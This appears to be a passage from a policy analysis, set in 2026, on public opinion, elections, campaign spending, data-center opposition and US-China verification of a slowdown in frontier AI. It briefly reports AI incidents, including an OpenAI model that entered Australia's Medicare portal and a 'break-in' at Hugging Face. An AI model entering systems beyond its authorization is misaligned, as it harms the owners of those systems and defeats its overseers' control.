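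The first two questions ask people to judge how things are going under a Republican president, which gives Republicans a reason to answer more positively. The question on testing asks about a specific measure associated with neither party, though that may change if one party makes a slowdown its signature policy. The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences on its main safety questions negligible, but its survey included only about 339 Republicans, so gaps of a few points in either direction could be sampling error.

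Younger voters are less worried about AI. The institute found that 41% of those under 35 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. Only 50% of the younger group preferred required to voluntary review, 15 points below the figure for all voters. Yet in the December Fox News poll, voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to favor a careful pace. The mention of China may explain this. According to Pew Research Center, 26% of adults under 30 think American leadership in AI is very important, compared with 56% of those 65 and over. Arguments for slowing AI because it is dangerous should therefore work better with older voters, but those voters are also the most likely to be persuaded by the counterargument about China.

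In Just Capital's survey, 78% of people who use AI every day supported a pause or slowdown, compared with 72% of all respondents. This is evidence against the idea that the public fears AI only because it hasn't tried it. But daily users were also more likely to call every possible downside of a pause a major problem, and 29% of them wanted an industry coalition to monitor safety. They may have stronger opinions about AI, since infrequent users more often said they weren't sure.

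AI researchers are more divided about speed than the public is. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, and about 35% thought slower progress would be better for humanity, while about 38% thought faster progress would be. Experts and the public agree more about regulation. In a Pew study published in 2025, 56% of AI experts and 58% of American adults were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Both surveys predate the break-in. The employees who signed the July statement show that concern is common inside the companies, but they chose to sign, so they are not a representative sample.

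### Britain, Europe and China

British opinion looks similar to American opinion. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, and 60% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. A less partisan survey, by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 72% of people in Britain would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62% about two years earlier.

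People in many countries trust the European Union more than the United States to regulate AI. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Voters might therefore accept an international agreement more readily if European inspectors helped to check compliance, although the EU currently has far too few of them.

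In a late 2025 poll by the public relations firm Edelman, 87% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticize a technology their government promotes. People who trust AI could also support a slowdown if other countries joined, so the poll is weak evidence of how people in China would view an agreement.

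### Whether people know enough to answer

One objection is that people barely understand the technology they are being asked about. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced than the United States in developing AI, and only 12% thought the reverse, although American companies make the most capable models. Another 33% weren't sure. Some people may have been thinking of robots or factories, but the argument that "we must keep our lead" won't make sense to anyone who believes China is already ahead.

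People will also give opinions they don't hold if a pollster makes it hard to avoid giving one. When AP-NORC asked about President Trump's handling of AI, 31% approved and 67% disapproved, so almost nobody was undecided. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, offered "not sure" as an answer, and 29% chose it, while 19% approved and 52% disapproved. The samples also differed, but perhaps a quarter of Americans have no firm view of the president's AI policy. Agree-or-disagree questions have a related weakness, because some people agree with almost any reasonable statement. That may partly explain why the AI Policy Institute found 86% support for a guaranteed off switch, which also seems to have no drawbacks.

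A common argument for consulting the public is that people don't need to understand a technology to judge who should bear its risks. Someone who can't explain how a reactor works can still decide whether cheaper electricity is worth living near one. This argument works for questions about goals, such as how much danger is acceptable, whether companies should decide that for themselves, and how long a patient should wait for a safer model to find a cure. But CAISI can't use a poll to decide whether to cap training compute or make companies wait nine months before using a new model for research, because choosing between methods does require understanding the technology.

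Deliberative forums measure what people think after they have learned more about an issue. Organizers choose a varied group of citizens, let them question experts who disagree, and record their views at the end. In 2023, Meta paid for a forum on how chatbots should behave, and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran it with more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants accepted humanlike chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to one. Later that year, a "People's Panel" of 11 members of the British public followed the events around the government's AI Safety Summit and called for a global body to govern AI.

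The Stanford forum was about features of existing products, and a group of 11 is too small to represent a country, so neither shows much about how fast the public wants AI to develop. A forum on slowing down could bring together several hundred randomly chosen people, let them hear from Amodei, Sacks and patients waiting for new treatments, and poll them before and after. If support for a slowdown fell from 70% to 40% over a weekend, legislators should expect a public campaign against it to succeed too.

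## How public pressure reaches governments and companies

Public opinion slows AI development only if somebody acts on it. Voters can elect legislators who will pass a law limiting development, employees can resign, and residents can stop a company from building a data center. Some of these actions put pressure on every developer. Others leave one company with less money or fewer staff while its rivals carry on, which makes a coordinated slowdown less likely.

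| Route | What could slow developers together | What would mostly hurt one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | A majority that passes the same limit for everyone | Hearings and subpoenas aimed at one company |
| Campaign money | Support for candidates who favor common rules | Support for rules that suit one donor |
| Incidents | New rules for the industry after one company's accident | Lawsuits against the company that disclosed it |
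| Opposition to data centers | Limits across most places where companies could build | A ban in the one town a company had chosen |
| Customers | Large buyers that demand proof of restraint from every supplier | A boycott that sends users to a rival |
| Employees | Staff at several companies making the same demand | Resignations at the most cautious company |
| Investors | Pressure from funds that own shares in all the developers | A sale of one developer's shares |

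To work like the fine in the two-company game, a boycott also has to hurt only the companies that race. If it costs a company the same amount whether it slows down or races, the company's best choice doesn't change. Few customers or voters can tell which companies are racing, so an evaluator or a regulator would need to tell them.

### The alarm before the September declarations

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after four months, and said that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and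 put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

Four days later, Amodei called for pacing, and the leaders of three rivals agreed. Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. But Amodei cited the speed of progress and the Hugging Face break-in instead, and he had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. In an interview on September 11, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman said that OpenAI would delay going public. The resignation may have affected when the leaders spoke and how many of them did, but there is little evidence that it changed their minds.

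Its effect on Congress is easier to see. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members had called for urgent action within three days. Some of their proposals were older. Representative Lieu promoted the kill-switch bill from July. He and Moran had introduced it only two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so even that bill was probably not a response to the attack. The events of 2026 fit the political scientist John Kingdon's argument that advocates keep proposals ready and wait for a problem that makes officials want one.

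*Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September 17, 107 House Democrats had asked Speaker Johnson to cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards. Responding to the general alarm about AI, Johnson said the companies "can self-police", and President Trump called the danger a "hoax". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no bill with enough support to pass. The AI bill that Johnson planned to bring to a vote dealt narrowly with data centers.

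### The midterm elections

On November 3, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands. AI was probably a small part of the reason. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy.

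Data centers mattered to voters, but it is hard to tell how many votes they changed. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, and big majorities opposed having one built in their community. But most Republicans also opposed a local data center, and they still mostly voted Republican.

*How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites an analysis that found that the lawmakers who most strongly supported faster data center construction were the most likely to lose their elections. If most of them were Republicans, they would have lost more often than other lawmakers that year regardless of their views on data centers. A fairer test would compare them with Republicans in similar districts who had not spoken about the issue.

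Wisconsin offers better evidence that public pressure changed a politician's position. According to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), David Crowley, the Democratic candidate for governor, opposed a moratorium on data centers until a Republican opponent pressed for a harder line. Crowley then supported a moratorium and won.

The new majority takes office in January 2027 and can't pass a limit on AI development alone. Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats before the election, so seven gains and no losses would give Democrats 54. They need 60 votes to end a filibuster and 67 to override a veto, and Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that the president could veto any federal bill. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer still predicted that a bill on frontier models would pass in early 2027 and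 that Trump might sign it, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

By early December, members of Congress had proposed the SAFE, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER bills, all stricter than the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The election is a plausible cause, because from January Democrats will no longer need Republican leaders to schedule a vote. Unlike the June draft, the later bills would not preempt stronger state laws, which fits this explanation especially well.

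But FRONTIER dates from July, and the later texts followed the summer's incidents and the September declarations as well, so we can't tell from the timing which of these events mattered most. Many Democrats had told Solender in September that they would take up AI in 2027 if they won, so the election probably affected when they could act more than whether they wanted to.

### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write the laws. They gave to super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network, supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Public First, which has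 significant backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) on a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost his congressional primary even though Public First outspent Leading the Future in the race by nearly two to one. Leading the Future helped defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

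A defeat like that can still frighten other candidates into silence, but it doesn't seem to have done so in the fall, at least on data centers. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, nearly five times what the AI super PACs spent in total. Democrats outspent Republicans on these ads by more than three to one.

Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, but this is only weak evidence that the money was wasted, because Republicans generally did badly that year. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats, where a donation earns the goodwill of a candidate who will win anyway. Any effect of that spending would show up later, in votes on bills.

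The split between the donors may matter more to a coordinated slowdown than how much they give in total. A legislator who supports common rules for all developers can expect help from one network and attacks from the other, which is easier to withstand than attacks from a united industry. But the split also means that people at companies whose leaders endorsed pacing in September are paying for opposite policies.

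### Local resistance to data centers

Opponents of data centers have had the clearest victories. Stan reports that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. The research project Data Center Watch tracked 34 winning candidates for governor. Of these, 32 support stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 support bans or moratoriums.

One town's ban on data centers hurts the company that planned to build there and helps rivals that already have enough computing power. Technology writer Casey Newton points out that companies can move data centers to other states or countries. Bans in enough places would act more like a national cap on compute, which would slow everyone, though perhaps not by much. Suppose opposition cut the yearly growth of compute from 2.5-fold to twofold, while training methods still became three times as efficient each year. A hundredfold gain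 in effective compute would take 2.6 years instead of 2.3, a delay of three to four months. Companies could shorten this delay by serving fewer customers and using the freed chips for training.

Most residents complain about other things, among which Edwards lists electricity bills, water and noise. Clayton Tucker, who won the race for agriculture commissioner in Texas, told the Associated Press that ranchers everywhere were worried about their water. A company can satisfy these people by paying for its own power and recycling its water, and still train models as fast as before.

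The responses so far have addressed the public's specific complaints. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds. Crowley was considering rules on disclosing water and energy use, getting local consent, and protecting households from the cost. These may be good policies, but they don't limit the pace of AI development.

States could ask for more, since developers need their land, electricity and tax breaks. Wisconsin, for example, exempts data centers from sales tax, and Crowley wants to abolish the exemption. A state could instead keep such an exemption only for developers that admit outside evaluators and comply with a limit that applies to all developers. One state alone would probably just lose the construction, so the states with the best sites would have to make the same offer.

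### Customers, employees and investors

A boycott after an accident mostly moves users to a rival, which may be no safer. A large buyer, such as a bank or a government, could do better by requiring all the developers it buys from to let evaluators check their compliance with a shared limit. But it would then have to refuse even the best model if the model's developer didn't comply, and few buyers would want to do that while their competitors used it. Some customers also want faster progress, as the subscribers' lawsuit shows.

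Employees have more influence because companies struggle to replace them. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. In response, Google let the contract expire, but other companies took over the work. In 2023, when OpenAI's board fired CEO Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Employees can evidently overrule a board, though in this case they weren't asking it to slow down.

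*Pacing the Frontier* avoided the weakness of the Google protest because its signatories organized across companies and addressed the government. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who presumably have some say over how fast their own companies go. OpenAI and Anthropic then paused training, which Nolan attributes partly to the statement, although both companies were also investigating their own incidents. The pauses were short, and on August 28 OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than Astra.

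Resignations draw attention to the danger, but they can also make a company less cautious, because the people who leave are often those who worried most. Employees who want every developer to slow down may do more good by staying and offering, at each company, to accept slower work and lower bonuses if staff at rival companies do the same.

Investors in one developer usually want it to beat its competitors. A pension fund that owns shares in all the developers gains little when one takes customers from another, and it would lose a great deal in a disaster that damaged the whole economy. That gives the fund a reason to support a limit on all developers, although a slowdown could also end the optimism about AI that supports share prices. Founders control the votes at some developers, so the fund might have little influence there. OpenAI's decision to delay its share sale reduced investor pressure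 to grow only at OpenAI.

### When popular support does not become law

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. In three surveys that summer, the AI Policy Institute found that between 59% and 70% of Californians supported it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, arguing that it regulated large models even when people used them for harmless purposes but ignored smaller ones that might be dangerous.

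Support for the bill was weaker than it looked. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, commissioned a poll that described it unfavorably and found 28% in favor and 46% against. The opponents, who included OpenAI, Google, Meta, many investors and several California Democrats in Congress, also cared more than most voters did. Newsom could not run for governor again, so voters had no easy way to punish him for vetoing the bill. The legislature could have overridden the veto with two-thirds of each house, but it had not overridden any governor in more than forty years. Public support eventually led to a weaker law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025 and which does not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

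The veto is consistent with what Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They compared 1,779 survey questions about proposed federal policies between 1981 and 2002 with what the government did in the next four years. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. The average citizen's preferences had almost no separate effect once they accounted for the views of affluent people and organized interest groups.

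Christopher Wlezien and two colleagues responded in 2017 that middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about 90% of those questions. Where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time, only slightly more often than middle-income Americans did. A slowdown is possible under either finding. If organized interests decide policy, the split among AI companies improves the chances of a law, since most of the industry opposed SB 1047. If ordinary voters have more influence than Gilens and Page believed, they still need to care enough about the issue to use it.

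Wlezien had earlier compared public opinion to a thermostat in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). People don't keep a precise policy in mind. They ask for more or less of it, depending on the gap between what they want and what they think the government is doing:

demand for more regulation = regulation wanted − regulation perceived

When politicians respond to public demand for regulation, they close the gap between how much regulation people want and how much they think they have, and the demand falls. This is how a democracy should work if people judge policy accurately. But suppose the public wants AI regulation at 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 and believes it is at 2, a gap of 5. If the president and six companies then sign a voluntary accord and voters conclude that regulation has risen to 5, the gap falls to 2, even if no developer slows down. A symbolic rule can therefore be worse than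 no rule, because it reduces the public pressure that might have produced a real one. Pollsters could check whether the White House Accord had this effect by asking people whether they think AI companies are now under stricter control.

### The nuclear freeze movement

In the early 1980s, a mass movement tried to get the United States and the Soviet Union to stop their nuclear arms race together. Randall Forsberg, an American defense researcher, had urged peace groups in 1979 to stop demanding that the United States halt alone and to ask both countries to halt. The resulting appeal called for "an immediate, mutual freeze" on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, according to *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement*.

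Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how quickly support for a nuclear freeze spread. In June 1982, nearly a million people demonstrated in New York. That fall, voters approved freeze referendums in nine of the ten states that held them. Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72%, the same figure that Just Capital found in August 2026 for pausing or slowing AI.

The freeze movement had some concrete effects. In December 1982, Congress held up money for the MX missile. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) describes this as the first time a modern president had lost a vote on an important weapons program. But the superpowers never negotiated a freeze. The House passed a freeze resolution in 1983, the Senate rejected one, and President Reagan won re-election the next year.

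Historians disagree about how much the movement contributed to the arms agreements of the late 1980s and early 1990s. Wittner gives it a large share of the credit. In April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". His former national security adviser told Wittner that the White House had seen the movement as a serious political threat. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, met leaders of the movement and said that its demands had influenced Soviet thinking.

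Peterson (2011) argues in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* that Wittner gives the antinuclear movement too much credit. Reagan's buildup continued despite the movement, which had lost its force before the 1984 election. The recession also helped the movement grow, because Americans saw military spending rise while social programs shrank. Other historians, including John Lewis Gaddis, credit the buildup with bringing the Soviet Union to terms. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, replies that former Soviet leaders denied this. The Soviet response before Gorbachev also counts against this view. After American missiles arrived in Western Europe in late 1983, the Kremlin broke off talks and resumed its own deployments, according to History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?*.

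There is fairly good evidence that the movement changed what Reagan said and made negotiation more attractive to him. The evidence that it caused the agreements is much weaker, because they came only after the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted them. Even then, restraint by one side was not enough. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in early 1987.

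Nuclear freeze campaigners in the United States could vote against only one of the two governments in the arms race. American voters are in a better position to influence the AI developers in their own country, because Congress can bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI with a single law. But these voters have no more influence over Chinese developers than the freeze campaigners had over the Kremlin before Gorbachev.

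### Partisan division and fading attention

The Reagan White House tried to break up the freeze coalition by appealing to its religious members on abortion and school prayer. In 1984, the Democrats put the freeze in their platform and then lost the presidential election. AI could become a partisan issue in the same way, especially now that the president has called the danger a hoax, but it hasn't yet. The Republicans Moran, Maloy, Banks and Hawley have all sponsored bills on AI security or safety, and in September Trahan spoke at an event in Washington that also featured Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. Since Democrats are short of 60 votes in the Senate, a slowdown that only they supported would probably fail there.

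Public attention may be harder to keep than Republican support. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that the public becomes alarmed about a problem, learns what solving it would take, and gradually loses interest. News coverage of the freeze fell rapidly after 1983. Newton recalls that Congress spent years debating social media after the 2016 election without passing meaningful regulation. Another break-in would probably revive interest in AI, but continued work on legislation would then depend on accidents.

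Laws can outlast the public attention that produced them. Americans worried less about pollution a few years after 1970, but the Environmental Protection Agency, which President Nixon created that year, kept working. A limit on the pace of AI development would be most likely to survive if Congress put it into effect while people still cared. The SAFE Act's 18-month delay could postpone its limits until January 2029, when the next president takes office.

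## Foreign developers and agreements between countries

An American limit on the pace of AI development would not bind Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. If they keep their pace while American developers slow down, the American lead shrinks, and companies that see this coming will expect Congress to repeal the limit. How long the United States can slow down alone depends on how far ahead its developers are and how much their rivals learn from them. To slow down for longer, it would need an agreement that lets each government check that the others are complying.

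### How much time a lead buys

Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei's view that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. Early in 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that this lead had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. Anthropic, which wants stricter export controls, writes that Chinese developers are "not far behind" in model intelligence and that a shortage of computing power holds them back.

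If Chinese developers improve their models at a constant speed whatever American developers do, Amodei is right, because the Americans' lead sets the total delay however much they slow down. With a seven-month lead, American developers who halve their speed lose half a month of that lead every month, so the Chinese catch up after fourteen months. By then the Americans have made seven months' worth of progress, which is a delay of seven months. If they stop completely, the Chinese catch up in seven months, and the delay is again seven months.

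But Chinese developers may slow down too if they have less to copy, as the AI Futures Project argues. Let a be the share of their progress that doesn't depend on American work. The delay then becomes

delay = lead ÷ a.

If half of Chinese progress is independent, a seven-month lead buys fourteen months. If only a fifth is, it buys almost three years.

Nobody has a good estimate of a. OpenAI has claimed, without publishing its evidence, that DeepSeek trained a model on the outputs of GPT-4o. According to a commentary from LawAI, the Institute for Law and AI, Chinese developers may not be able to build the best models from scratch if this is true. *America First*, a newsletter article, asserts that only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether the United States could therefore slow down alone. That claim probably underrates Chinese research, since American developers have adopted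 training methods that DeepSeek published. The value of a would also rise during a long slowdown, as Chinese companies ran out of things to copy and did more of their own research.

The two countries may also be moving at different speeds. If every American developer has doubled its speed, as METR estimates Anthropic has, and Chinese developers have not, halving the American speed would not shrink the lead. But Chinese developers may have sped up too. To know how long American developers could slow down without losing their lead, the American government would have to measure Chinese progress from outside China, and METR could barely measure Anthropic's progress even from inside the company.

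### What a lead in models is worth

Amodei fears that if Chinese projects pulled ahead, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds that Amodei asserts the risk of military domination more than he demonstrates it. An army of drones requires factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers as well as a good model. Bauschard would ask whether any given lead in AI holds up outside a benchmark, whether the other side has countermeasures, and whether the lead will outlast the next model release.

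By those tests, a lead of a few months probably matters most in hacking, where the weapon is mostly software, and much less where a country must first build factories. Recursive self-improvement could make a short lead more valuable by turning it into a long one. Bauschard answers that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh everything else, nobody should assume the leading country will still control it.

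A very large American lead would also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought American companies were close to a decisive advantage. LawAI argues that if the two countries are already level, they should race less, because each would be cutting corners for an advantage it could not expect to keep.

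### Export controls and smuggled chips

To protect the American lead, Amodei wants the United States to stop selling China AI chips and the machines that make them, crack down on distillation, and improve security at AI companies. Shultz objects that distillation is a commercial problem rather than a threat to national security. Blocking distillation would lengthen the American lead, but it would also make Chinese progress less dependent on American models, so a later American slowdown would do less to slow China.

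Controls on chips work only if officials can enforce them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. At the time, the Commerce Department had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

In December 2025, prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or less than 4% of CNAS's central estimate for a single year. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries' data centers, often legally.

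US policy has also been inconsistent. President Trump has resisted slowing down on the grounds that it would help China catch up, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue, even though better chips also help China catch up.

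In the longer term, export controls could make an agreement harder to verify. Nvidia and its suppliers know roughly how many chips they have made, which gives inspectors a number to start from. If the controls push Chinese developers towards Huawei's chips, only Chinese companies and officials will have records of how many were made.

### Models that anyone can download

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so anyone can retrain one to remove its safeguards. A government can stop a developer from publishing the next version, but it can't recall the copies that people already have.

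Chinese developers can weaken a limit on American developers in two ways. If the American developers hold back a dangerous capability while they study it, a Chinese developer may publish a model with the same capability some months later. Customers who can't get a better American model may also switch to a Chinese one, so American developers could lose revenue by complying.

Published weights make testing easier because officials don't need the developer's permission. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found that agents built on the most secure of them were twelve times as likely as American models to follow malicious instructions. Officials learn nothing from such tests about models that a Chinese company keeps internal.

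The two governments could agree to stop companies from publishing the weights of models above some level of capability. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, since anyone can see when weights are published, though weights stolen and published by someone else might look like a breach. China's government might want such a rule anyway, because it can't easily control what people do with a powerful hacking model on their own computers.

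### What each agreement would have to verify

ABC News reports that Amodei described several levels of agreement with China. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still, and a limit on the overall pace of development would go furthest.

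| Agreement | What each side would have to check | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow dangerous uses | Released models refuse to help, and no secret weapons program uses AI | Biologists who can test models, and intelligence agencies |
| Tests before release | The other side ran the agreed test honestly, on the model it released | Secure laboratories and staff who can repeat the test |
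| Limit on recursive self-improvement | Which models a company's researchers use, and for how much of their work | Inspectors who can read internal records, or informants |
| Limit on overall pace | How many chips there are, where they are and what they are training | Chip records, satellite images, data-center inspections and engineers |

A ban on using AI to make biological weapons is plausible because neither the American nor the Chinese government wants terrorists to have them, but verification would be poor. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret program after signing it. American officials could test whether a Chinese chatbot helps with a pathogen, but only spies could find out what a military laboratory was doing.

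To share testing, each country could run the same test on its own models and let the other repeat it on the released versions. A test of hacking ability is sensitive because it shows which attacks its designers know about, so the two governments might have to start with tests of ability in biology.

The limit on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest to verify, because the work happens in software inside companies. China is unlikely to let American evaluators into DeepSeek when even OpenAI restricts their access. A country would also gain the most by secretly violating this limit, so each government would want strong evidence that others were complying before restricting its own companies.

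A limit on pace could rely on things inspectors can count. A data center with 100,000 chips needs about 140 megawatts, enough for roughly 100,000 American homes, and its power lines and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. At the chip speeds assumed earlier for a compute cap, the center could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need eight years for the same run. A country could link a hundred hidden sites, with some loss of speed, but it would need 100,000 chips that the inspectors didn't know about. CNAS's estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024 alone is higher than that.

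Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were used for. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and rerun small pieces of the training to check that the fingerprints matched the record. If 1% of the chips had been used for a secret run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, whether the country had 100,000 chips or ten million.

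The sampling is easier than the rest of verification. Someone would also have to build chips that the owner couldn't tamper with, and find a way for inspectors to rerun the training without learning how to copy the model. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it isn't yet clear what is technically possible.

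Amodei compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. The first, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count. It did not limit warheads, and the United States and the Soviet Union put more of them on each missile. A cap on chips would similarly leave companies free to find better training methods.

### The incident channel

On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal covers much less than any of the measures above, and it did not include chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

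Five days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints this text beside the Chinese version, which is nearly identical but uses "AI" instead of "Super Intelligence". People's Daily Online published China's list of results in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which adds that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

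The channel might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If the OpenAI model that entered Australia's Medicare portal in June had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Chinese officials could easily have mistaken the intrusion for an American attack. That month, the Council on Foreign Relations relayed reports that Anthropic had engineers working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations, and those reports would have made an innocent explanation harder to believe.

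Warnings between the United States and China about AI incidents are useful only if one government sends them and the other responds. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to talk regularly before an emergency. The American government also depends on its companies to report incidents, which no federal law requires them to do.

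On November 11, Bessent still hoped to set up the channel with China and exchange standards for testing models at that month's summit in Shenzhen, according to the Chinese news report *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (凤凰网, 2026). Six days later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

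### China's own oversight

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Congress has not given an American agency the power to impose such requirements. A 2024 Chinese technical standard calls for developers to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Many of the risks concern political content, discrimination and privacy, and passing provides little evidence about whether a model could escape its developer's control.

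The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. As a result, they largely do not cover recursive self-improvement, and neither do most American and European rules. But Chinese officials can pressure companies in other ways, and could probably slow domestic developers faster than the US government could slow American ones.

It is less clear that they want to. Leicht and Singer report that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share sale only days before its earlier appeal in June. Chinese officials also have reason to distrust a plan for them to slow down while the United States withholds chips.

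Even so, Xi said during the September visit that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Leicht and Singer think Beijing's position may change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Shultz criticizes Amodei for implying, without evidence, that people in China don't care about losing control of AI.

In 2025, Chinese research groups formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in talks with foreign testing institutes. China does not belong to the international network of AI institutes that the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and others launched in 2024. Members have tested models together, which helps them find out why two laboratories get different results. The Institute for Progress recommends that national institutes also develop verification methods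 together, and that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare for verification. The network could work on these methods now, but China would have to help design any inspections it was going to accept.

### Whether a treaty is realistic

Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress advised against expecting a treaty but said the two sides should discuss loss of control and how to moderate the speed of development. *The scramble*, a forum post, argues that there probably won't be time for a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and about two more to enter into force. The post predicts that leaders will instead bargain under pressure, more as they did in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

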